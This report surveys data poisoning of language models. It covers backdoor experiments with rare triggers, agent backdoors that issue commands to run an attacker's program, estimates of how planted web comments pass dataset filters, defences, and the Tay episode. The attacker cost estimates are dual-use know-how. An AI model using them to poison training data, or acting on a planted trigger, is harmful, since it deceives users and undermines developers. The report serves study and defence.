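|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
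| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

The poison rate did not determine success. The 250 documents that worked on the largest model made up about the same share of its training data as 12 would have in the smallest model's, yet even 100 were too few for the smallest model.

The difference between the two measures is much greater for a dataset like Olmo 3's. 250 such documents would make up about one in 14 million of its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Matching the smallest model's poison rate would take about 120,000 documents, and reaching 0.1 percent, a rate common in earlier research, would take 3.5 million. Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that scale, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

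The main comparison also changed model size and the amount of training data together. Larger models trained on more data, which diluted the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate these effects because they varied the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, though these runs covered only a fourfold range of data, up to 40 tokens per parameter.

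### Why clean text does not dilute a rare trigger

Each step of pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the correct next token more likely, so every poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and gibberish. Ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so even a billion more of them would not train the model to continue it with normal text. They can weaken the link only indirectly, by changing parameters the link depends on.

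False claims about familiar subjects are different, because clean data contains many true statements about them. As a simplification, suppose that a model repeats a claim in proportion to how often it appears in training data about the subject. If *k* poisoned documents give a false answer and *m* clean documents give the true one, the false answer's share is *k*/(*k* + *m*). For a unique trigger, *m* is zero, so the share is 100 percent however large the dataset is. The model still needs enough repetitions to learn the link, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. For a vaccine that 100,000 clean documents describe correctly, 250 false documents would make up about 0.25 percent of the total. If the dataset and the number of correct documents were ten times larger, the share would be about 0.025 percent.

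On this account, the effect of poison depends mainly on its share of the text about one subject, which can be large even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny. A lie about a famous vaccine would compete with a great deal of accurate text, but a false claim about bixonimania or one of Zhemao's imaginary Tatar uprisings would compete with almost none, so a model might learn it as easily as a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues tested neither kind of claim, so this remains a prediction.

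The researchers also tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Models train on batches, groups of examples that they process together before each adjustment. Each poisoned example was less effective when its batch contained more poison, so the number needed varied. In one test with batches made entirely of poison, the model needed four batches, or about 4,000 examples, to learn the backdoor well. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

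### Further clean training and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned example, which weakened the German backdoor only slowly. Its success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had originally mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why. In one test, the extra training also made the backdoor harder to discover, because the model stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

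The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Here the poison taught Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger. The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted the results with a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

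success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

As *β* grows, the exponent on *n* quickly approaches zero, so dataset size soon stops mattering. By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. For the Pythia pretraining tests, the best formula did not include dataset size. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

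They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. An outsider who plants text in someone else's training data doesn't know or control that setting. The order of the data also mattered. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

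### Which poisons survive post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training, and Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models. They ran a smaller test on the German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia and below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test probably overstates how well ordinary post-training removes backdoors, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them.

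Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic procedure in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1 percent) were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four kinds of poison still had a measurable effect afterwards.

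| Intended effect | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeat private instructions from the input | Yes | Survived, most clearly in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a product or a false fact | No | Survived, with a consistent bias towards the planted claim |

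The attack may have failed with harmful requests because safety training includes many examples of refusing them, while nothing in post-training deals with gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The trigger did change the answers, but often made them incoherent. Earlier research on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, had found that harmful behaviour could survive safety training. But the researchers planted those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which a person posting on the web could not do.

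The gibberish poison also survived at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens, but 100,000 tokens had no clear effect. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' experiments, where about 170,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so they could not have discovered that the number of documents mattered more than the poison rate. They also stopped training at about 5 percent of the original Olmo run. A 7-billion-parameter model that completed that run would have trained on nearly 300 tokens per parameter, far beyond the range in which either team tested the effect of dilution.

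Belief manipulation is the most relevant result for someone who wants to influence a chatbot's ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 50 product comparisons, such as HP over Epson printers, and falsehoods in 50 factual ones, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They tested the models with new questions, checking to which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, which is a weaker test than having it write its own answer. If they divided the poison evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, more than twice as much text as the whole 250-document backdoor. They did not try smaller amounts.

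### False medical claims

Alber and colleagues tested a smaller amount of misinformation on a subject that ordinary training data covers well. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarizes their Nature Medicine study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and planted them in the Pile.

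In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. It also reports that the model's harmful content increased by 4.8 percent. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

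The cost is more striking than the size of the effect. Taken literally, a 4.8 percent increase means about 105 harmful answers where there would have been 100. Alber and colleagues used eight times as many documents as the gibberish experiment needed, yet changed the model's behaviour much less. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but it is consistent with the idea that accurate text in the training data weakens the effect of a false claim. A prankster would hardly notice such a small change, but someone trying to discourage vaccination might still value it, because the model could repeat the claims to many people who never searched for them.

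A poisoner's articles would add to the medical misinformation already online. TechSpot points out that some of that misinformation ends up in training data by accident.

### When the poison rate matters

People who want to make a model worse at everything cannot rely on a rare trigger. Their material has to compete with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage by corrupting a share of the pretraining data and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

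Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if *a* is 1, and to a hundredth if *a* is 2.

Halder and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the exponent *a* should normally be 2. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley. A little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to the poison rate, and near the bottom the ground rises with the square of that distance. In their trained models, however, the exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of its training.

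To explain this, the researchers analysed a simpler kind of model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise depends on the poison rate. The exponent *a* depends on how much data the model has for its size. In one case covered by their formulas, *a* is 2/3 when data is limited and 3/2 when it is abundant. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would then reduce the damage about 22-fold with limited data and 1,000-fold with abundant data.

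A fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the dataset grows. The figure of 250 documents, which anti-AI activists sometimes cite, applies to planting a hidden response to a rare phrase. Lowering the quality of a whole model would require poisoning a noticeable share of its training data, which one person probably couldn't do.

### A more harmful backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer.

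At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived post-training. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest model and 13.1 percent in the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it succeeded on only 10.5 percent in the largest model and 2.1 percent in the smallest. Ordinary tests of the poisoned models' abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

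Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison in the largest model's training data, using the rare trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 percent of prompts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real but very weak. With about 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8 percent. The team trained only one model at each of these levels and attributes the lower rate with more poison to chance.

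These results show that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour an attacker might want. The attack became more effective as models got larger in every setting that Hu and colleagues tried. They expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, although the largest of those had only 4 billion parameters.

### What one person could supply

A person with a computer can easily produce 420,000 tokens of text. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but someone posting website comments would have to post about 190,000 to get 250 into a dataset, if each had the 0.13 percent chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimate. Gibberish may be less likely to be included, because filters that measure perplexity could detect it.

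Anthropic cited this difficulty to defend publishing the findings. It argued that access to training data already limited attackers more than the amount of text they could supply, since anyone certain of getting one page into a dataset could make that page longer. This argument is only partly convincing, because a single long page may not have the same effect as 250 separate documents if a model needs repeated adjustments to learn the behaviour, and curation pipelines such as Olmo 3's remove pages that are too long.

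Estimates of the risk from Wikipedia depend on whether poison is measured as a share of the training data or as an absolute amount. Zhang and colleagues considered a poison rate of 0.1 percent practical because well-timed edits might alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of the original Olmo models' data, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of the total. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data, so the same calculation now gives less than 0.003 percent, far below the rate they tested. But this is still about 150 million tokens, over 350 times the amount in the 250 documents. Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would hinder an attacker less if they changed only a few hundred articles, although volunteers would quickly notice pages of random words.

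A lone poisoner who got a backdoor into a model could check it by typing the trigger into the finished chatbot, but the developer would not know which phrase to try. Anthropic still thinks that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before developers inspect the data and the trained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and see which ones survive. This would show whether a few hundred documents can still affect a model of commercial size.

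## What survives the filters when poison is posted as website comments

Unlike the expired domains and Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues studied, comments on other people's websites don't give an attacker a known target, but comment boxes are spread across the web. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, estimated how often a planted comment would get through the tools that the institute used to build Olmo 3's training data. They assumed that the attacker had automated posting software but no access to the developer's systems, and didn't know which pages a crawler would copy.

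### From comment box to dataset

The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for the code of comment systems and found it on 3.4 percent. On stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words per pair. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the program Olmo 3's developers used. Extraction removes menus and other clutter and sometimes removes comments too, but 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived. Finally, the team ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters.

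| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Heuristic filters (spam lists, length, symbols, repetition) | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filters (English only) | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filtering stages together pass 5.5 percent of pages, and 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13 percent.

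Most pages that fail the filters fail for reasons unrelated to poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, and Graf and colleagues found that planting a comment made no significant difference. The language filters remove so many pages because most of the web is not in English. The classifier scores a page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article can pass because the article scores well. In one example, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed easily.

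The team also asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The rewrites did not significantly improve survival. This is only partly reassuring because it suggests that the choice of page matters much more than the wording of the comment.

### The number of comments required

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiments with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many past the filters, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment box, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software could do.

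However, 250 comments contain much less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. At roughly 50 tokens each, the comments total 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the dataset, and would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many included. Nobody has tested whether 250 very short texts can plant a backdoor.

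Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is loose, because the figure for comments is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the dataset, while Wikipedia's is a share of finished documents. To reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that allows comments. Across the 252.6 billion documents that Ettinger and colleagues started with, that would take more than eight billion comments, although many of those documents are repeat copies. Comments are also short, while an average Wikipedia page in the collection has about 550 tokens, so even if the two shares were comparable, the comments would supply only about a sixth as much text as Wikipedia. The comparison does show that an attacker has many places to write besides Wikipedia, but not that one person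 could outweigh it.

### Advertisements

Advertising networks also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that a seller can't use them to get text into the training data, because the advertisement is not part of the page a crawler copies. A website sends out a page with an empty slot, and the visitor's browser then runs a script that fills the slot through an instant auction. Common Crawl stores the page without running the script. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

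Some crawlers run scripts, so the team collected 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9 percent of them held a frame from another website, whose contents text extraction can't read. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers; it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code. These results do not cover sponsored articles, which are ordinary page text, but a site owner has to approve each one.

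### What the simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted comments automatically on their own copies of WordPress rather than on real websites, to avoid harming the sites' users. WordPress runs 85 percent of the pages with comments that they counted, and they tested it with its default settings and anonymous commenting allowed. Many real sites have spam filters or moderators, and the team acknowledges that it may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. Only about 23 percent of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Someone unwilling to create accounts would therefore have about a 0.03 percent chance of getting a comment into the dataset through a random page, and would have to try more than 800,000 pages to get 250 comments in.

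A new comment reaches Common Crawl only if the crawler visits the page after someone posts the comment and before a moderator deletes it. The simulation also assumes that this always happens, because it replaces comments in pages that are already stored.

The estimate also depends heavily on the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online opposition to AI, ran the same sample of raw Common Crawl pages through three other open pipelines. C4 kept 15.3 percent of the pages, FineWeb 8.7 percent and DCLM-baseline 0.2 percent. If pages with comments fared like these samples, the inclusion probability would range from about 0.4 percent with C4 to 0.005 percent with DCLM-baseline, where an attacker would have to try about five million pages. The 0.13 percent figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate for one open dataset.

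### How far comments shift a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues next tested whether comments that passed the filters would change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Olmo 3's collection, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Each dataset contained poison about one pair of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. The team wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts favouring one side of each pair, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. Like Zhang and colleagues, they tested the models by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, which here were identical except that the names were swapped.

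For the main results, shown here for the largest model, the poison imitated chatbot transcripts.

| Poison rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

At the highest rate, the model preferred the favoured name 71.5 percent of the time before post-training, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model of the same size. Post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples, none of them about the rivals, removed most of the difference. About 40 percent of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 percent in the two largest.

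A developer could easily filter out text formatted as a chatbot transcript, so the team also tried poison with no labels, which looks more like a comment a person would write under an article. It shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but after post-training the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero. With only 20 test questions for each pair, even the 2.6-point shift could be partly chance.

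Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences survived post-training. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement, but neither tested this. These conflicting results do not yet show that post-training reliably removes planted preferences from large models.

### One person's influence on beliefs

The work needed to reach a fixed poison rate varies widely with the size of the dataset. At 50 tokens per comment, the dataset would have to contain roughly the following numbers of comments.

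| Model | Training tokens | Comments at 0.001% | Comments at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test model | 2.6 billion | 520 | 52,000 |
| Largest test model | 52 billion | 10,400 | 1 million |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 1.2 million | 118 million |

Since only about one comment in 25 survives extraction and filtering, an attacker would have to post about 30 million comments to reach a poison rate of 0.001 percent in Olmo 3's data. Software that posted one every second would need almost a year to do this, and nearly a century to reach 0.1 percent.

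The results suggest, however, that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the rate. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at a tenth of that rate were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their base models shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. Across all the models, the shift grew with the amount of poison and levelled off at about 20 points after a few million tokens. If this pattern held at any scale, about 260,000 posted comments, or three days' work for the same software, could shift a base model's preference by more than ten points. This is a large extrapolation, because Olmo 3's dataset is over 100 times larger than any in these tests.

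Few ordinary web pages compare Citroën with Renault directly, so this preference may be unusually easy to plant. Well-known facts appear to be harder to change. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training existing models on a mixture of true statements and false ones, such as one that replaced a hockey puck with a ball. The larger the false share, the more often the models gave the false answer. Models of every size gave the false answer more than 55 percent of the time only when at least 90 percent of the mixture was false.

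One person with posting software could plausibly influence what a base model outputs about an obscure product or a rarely discussed question, but probably not about a famous vaccine. Most people never use a base model, and the evidence from Graf and colleagues suggests that little of the influence would reach the finished chatbot. They expect speakers of less common languages to be more exposed, because an attacker needs fewer comments to dominate the text in those languages.

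### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers work best against poison that looks strange and are less effective against fluent poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted artificial text in a model's training data and found that a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned example as low quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested three sets of published poison against clean versions of the same texts, and the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Poison Fountain's output also survived some pipelines.

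Stricter filters also discard good text. In the same tests, FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3 percent of real technical documentation, largely because it requires most words to contain a letter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its training data, describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and volume. Its developers used a quality threshold for English and science pages but no classifier for mathematics, so the protection varied by subject. Some developers also rely on other people's filters, so a weakness in a popular filter can affect many models. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for personal devices, describes keeping each source's existing filters and training no separate quality classifier.

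Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether large models need such filters. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered one. Adding documents of random strings also did little harm to large models, which suggests that flooding the web with nonsense is unlikely to ruin them.

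Mohri and colleagues predict that leaving the whole archive unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10^30 computing operations. That is roughly a million times what Olmo 3's largest model needed, so this prediction will not lead developers to abandon filters soon. But it gives them a reason to loosen filters as computing power grows, which would let in more planted comments. The researchers measured how well models predict text, not whether models repeat falsehoods, and acknowledge that false text resembling good writing could still do harm.

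The size of training datasets limits how much a filter built to find poison can help. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, calculates that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that larger amount would still be only 0.00029 percent of the data. Many detection methods that work in small tests also reject too much harmless text to be practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, errors and damage to a dataset's quality as obstacles to filtering.

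### Duplicate removal

Removing exact copies cut the Beam developers' dataset from 245 billion pages to 97 billion. But duplicate removal does little against comments, because the same comment under two different articles leaves two different pages. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removed duplicate documents, planted comments survived at the same rate. A typical comment is also too short to trigger Olmo 3's removal of repeated passages.

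Removing near-duplicates can favour recent comments. When several versions of a page are almost identical, Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date, which is the most likely to include new comments. A pipeline that kept the oldest version would avoid this but lose corrections and updates.

Some developers compare meaning instead of wording. For *MobileLLM-R2*, they converted documents into lists of numbers that represent their content and removed those that were too similar, which cut 11.6 percent of the tokens. Applying this to individual comments might catch many rewordings of one claim, but it would require far more computing and could delete honest agreement, such as 500 customers complaining about the same faulty kettle. Even ordinary duplicate removal takes a lot of computing, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset, reports that the benefits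 vary considerably between languages.

### Machine rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted material | Share that survived rewriting |
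|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore protects well against the gibberish backdoor, since an attacker would need about 80 times as many comments to get the same number through. It does little to stop false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them and might even make them look more trustworthy than the original did. In the third case, the harmful answers survived 70 percent of the time, even though the triggers rarely did.

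Rewriting is expensive, mainly because a language model has to process every page, which amounts to trillions of tokens. It also removes some of the variety in how people write and can introduce mistakes.

### Separating comments from articles

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either remove comments before extracting the text or apply stricter filters to them. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) contrasts the extraction tool Trafilatura, which captures comments by design, with jusText, which concentrates on full sentences. Resiliparse, a fast, broad extractor, let in 22.8 percent of the unwanted page material in tests reported in *WCXB* (2026), compared with 6.6 percent for Trafilatura, but it also kept slightly more of the wanted text.

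Removing every comment would also discard the answers on forums and advice sites, which are often the most useful part of the page. *ReScraper* (2026) includes a compromise in its instructions for grading extraction tools: comments count as main content only on discussion pages. A filter using this rule would remove a remark under a newspaper article but keep an answer on a repair forum. It would have stopped many of the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation while removing little useful text, but it would not stop a false post on a forum.

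### Rules about sources

Developers could also give less weight to pages that anyone can write on without an account, as Graf and colleagues propose, but this would penalise many small blogs whose comments are harmless. The size of the loss is hard to predict, although publishers' opt-outs show how much data a rule about sources can remove. According to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, the opt-outs removed 80 billion tokens from the material available to Google DeepMind. *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google's A.I. Training*, citing a document shown in court, puts the original total at 160 billion.

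Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. Because WordPress is so common, stricter default settings there could protect many of the sites that allow comments. Website owners would have more work and get fewer genuine comments, while AI companies would get most of the benefit.

Comparing successive crawls of a page would reveal text added after its original publication, and Graf and colleagues suggest treating new contributions as higher risk. But every active discussion gains new comments, so this would flag many ordinary ones. It would also miss comments that were already there at the first crawl.

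Licensed text and printed books avoid most of these problems, because a stranger can't add a paragraph to a publisher's archive or a printed book. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "acquired physical texts" among the sources. But licences cost money, favour publishers large enough to negotiate, and don't guarantee accuracy. So far, developers have added licensed material to web data without replacing it. Anthropic's summary also lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler.

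### What leading laboratories disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summaries should contain. OpenAI and Google included only very brief passages about training data in the documents they published with GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 that November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In a separate privacy document, OpenAI (2025) said that it excluded websites known for spam and removed duplicates.

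Fuller summaries appeared in 2026, ahead of enforcement in August. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl as a source, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and describes filtering for quality, duplicates and safety. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions the same kinds of filtering but names no datasets. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 describes filtering only as a way to remove illegal content, but its technical report for Claude Fable 5 also mentions "deduplication and classification". OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 refers to "rigorous filtering".

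None of the three summaries mentions poisoning or gives the share of pages that a filter removes, and the template does not require either. Its section on data processing covers opt-outs and illegal content, with an optional box for anything else that all three companies left unanswered. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a grading project by the Dublin research group AIAL, found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency, Claude Opus 5 a C, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 a D+, and Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A.

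Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested an experimental filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained new models on what remained. This lowered the models' accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge by 33 percent relative to random guessing, without harming their useful abilities. The experiment shows that a developer can filter out a known subject. Finding false comments about cars or vaccines is harder, because the filter has to keep true statements on the same subject.

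Companies have some reason to keep their filters secret, since an attacker could use a published filter to test poison in advance. Graf and colleagues raise this concern about open datasets, but when they used feedback from Olmo 3's filters to improve their own comments, it made almost no difference. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from repeating the inclusion calculation for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so nobody outside those companies knows whether a planted comment's chance of reaching these models is closer to one in 250 or one in 20,000.

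## Trolls, paid raters and uploaded datasets

Developers also train models on material they ask for. They pay people to rate answers, record clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and download datasets that volunteers upload. Most of this goes into post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining, so one person can supply a larger share of the data. But a developer who asks for data can decide who contributes and what each contributor sees.

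### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," the company promised, as quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Microsoft took Tay offline within about a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages.

According to a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article stored in the AI Incident Database, someone posted a link to Tay on 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood the chatbot with racist and misogynistic language. 4chan is an anonymous message board known for trolling. Users had found that Tay would post any sentence that followed the words "repeat after me", and the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) found traces of this trick on 4chan's politics board.

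Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, and many of the worst were copies of sentences users had told it to repeat, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Copying a sentence on command requires no learning, so these tweets are not evidence of data poisoning. Microsoft could have stopped them by removing the command.

Some offensive replies came without any such command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The IEEE Spectrum article treats this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. In *TayAndYou*, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity found that many of Tay's most talked-about replies nearly matched older posts, including one from a month earlier, and concluded instead that its training data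 was toxic before the launch. He thinks Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

Microsoft's statements leave it unclear whether trolls retrained Tay. In one, the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which fits the repeat command. In another, it said that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggests that conversations did change the model. The Verge also found that Tay called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism within 15 hours, so the trolls had not given it a consistent outlook. The episode is only weak evidence that trolls retrained a chatbot, though it is strong evidence that they will attack a public one together.

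### The attempt to corrupt reCAPTCHA

Members of 4chan had considered corrupting a shared dataset seven years earlier. Their target was reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs while helping to digitise old books. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. Each user saw two distorted words. The system already knew one, the control word, and used it to check that the user was human. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other. The system showed this second word to several people and accepted a reading once it had at least 2.5 votes, with each person counting as one vote and each of two software programs as half.

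In April 2009 a group calling itself Anonymous used software to rig Time magazine's online poll of influential people, until Time added reCAPTCHA, which blocked the software. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that the group then planned to type the control words correctly and enter "penis" for every unknown word. If reCAPTCHA came to accept that answer, their software could pass the test again. They also liked the idea that the word would appear at random in digital books for years.

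The plan failed. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the group had submitted about 200,000 answers after Time added the test, while reCAPTCHA handled more than 400 million a week. Even if all 200,000 had contained the rude word and arrived in a single week, they would have made up 0.05 percent of the total. The system assigned words to users at random, so the chance that the first three people to see a word all belonged to the group would have been 0.0005³, or about one in eight billion. Von Ahn thought the group would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to make any progress, which would have raised the chance to about one in 8,000.

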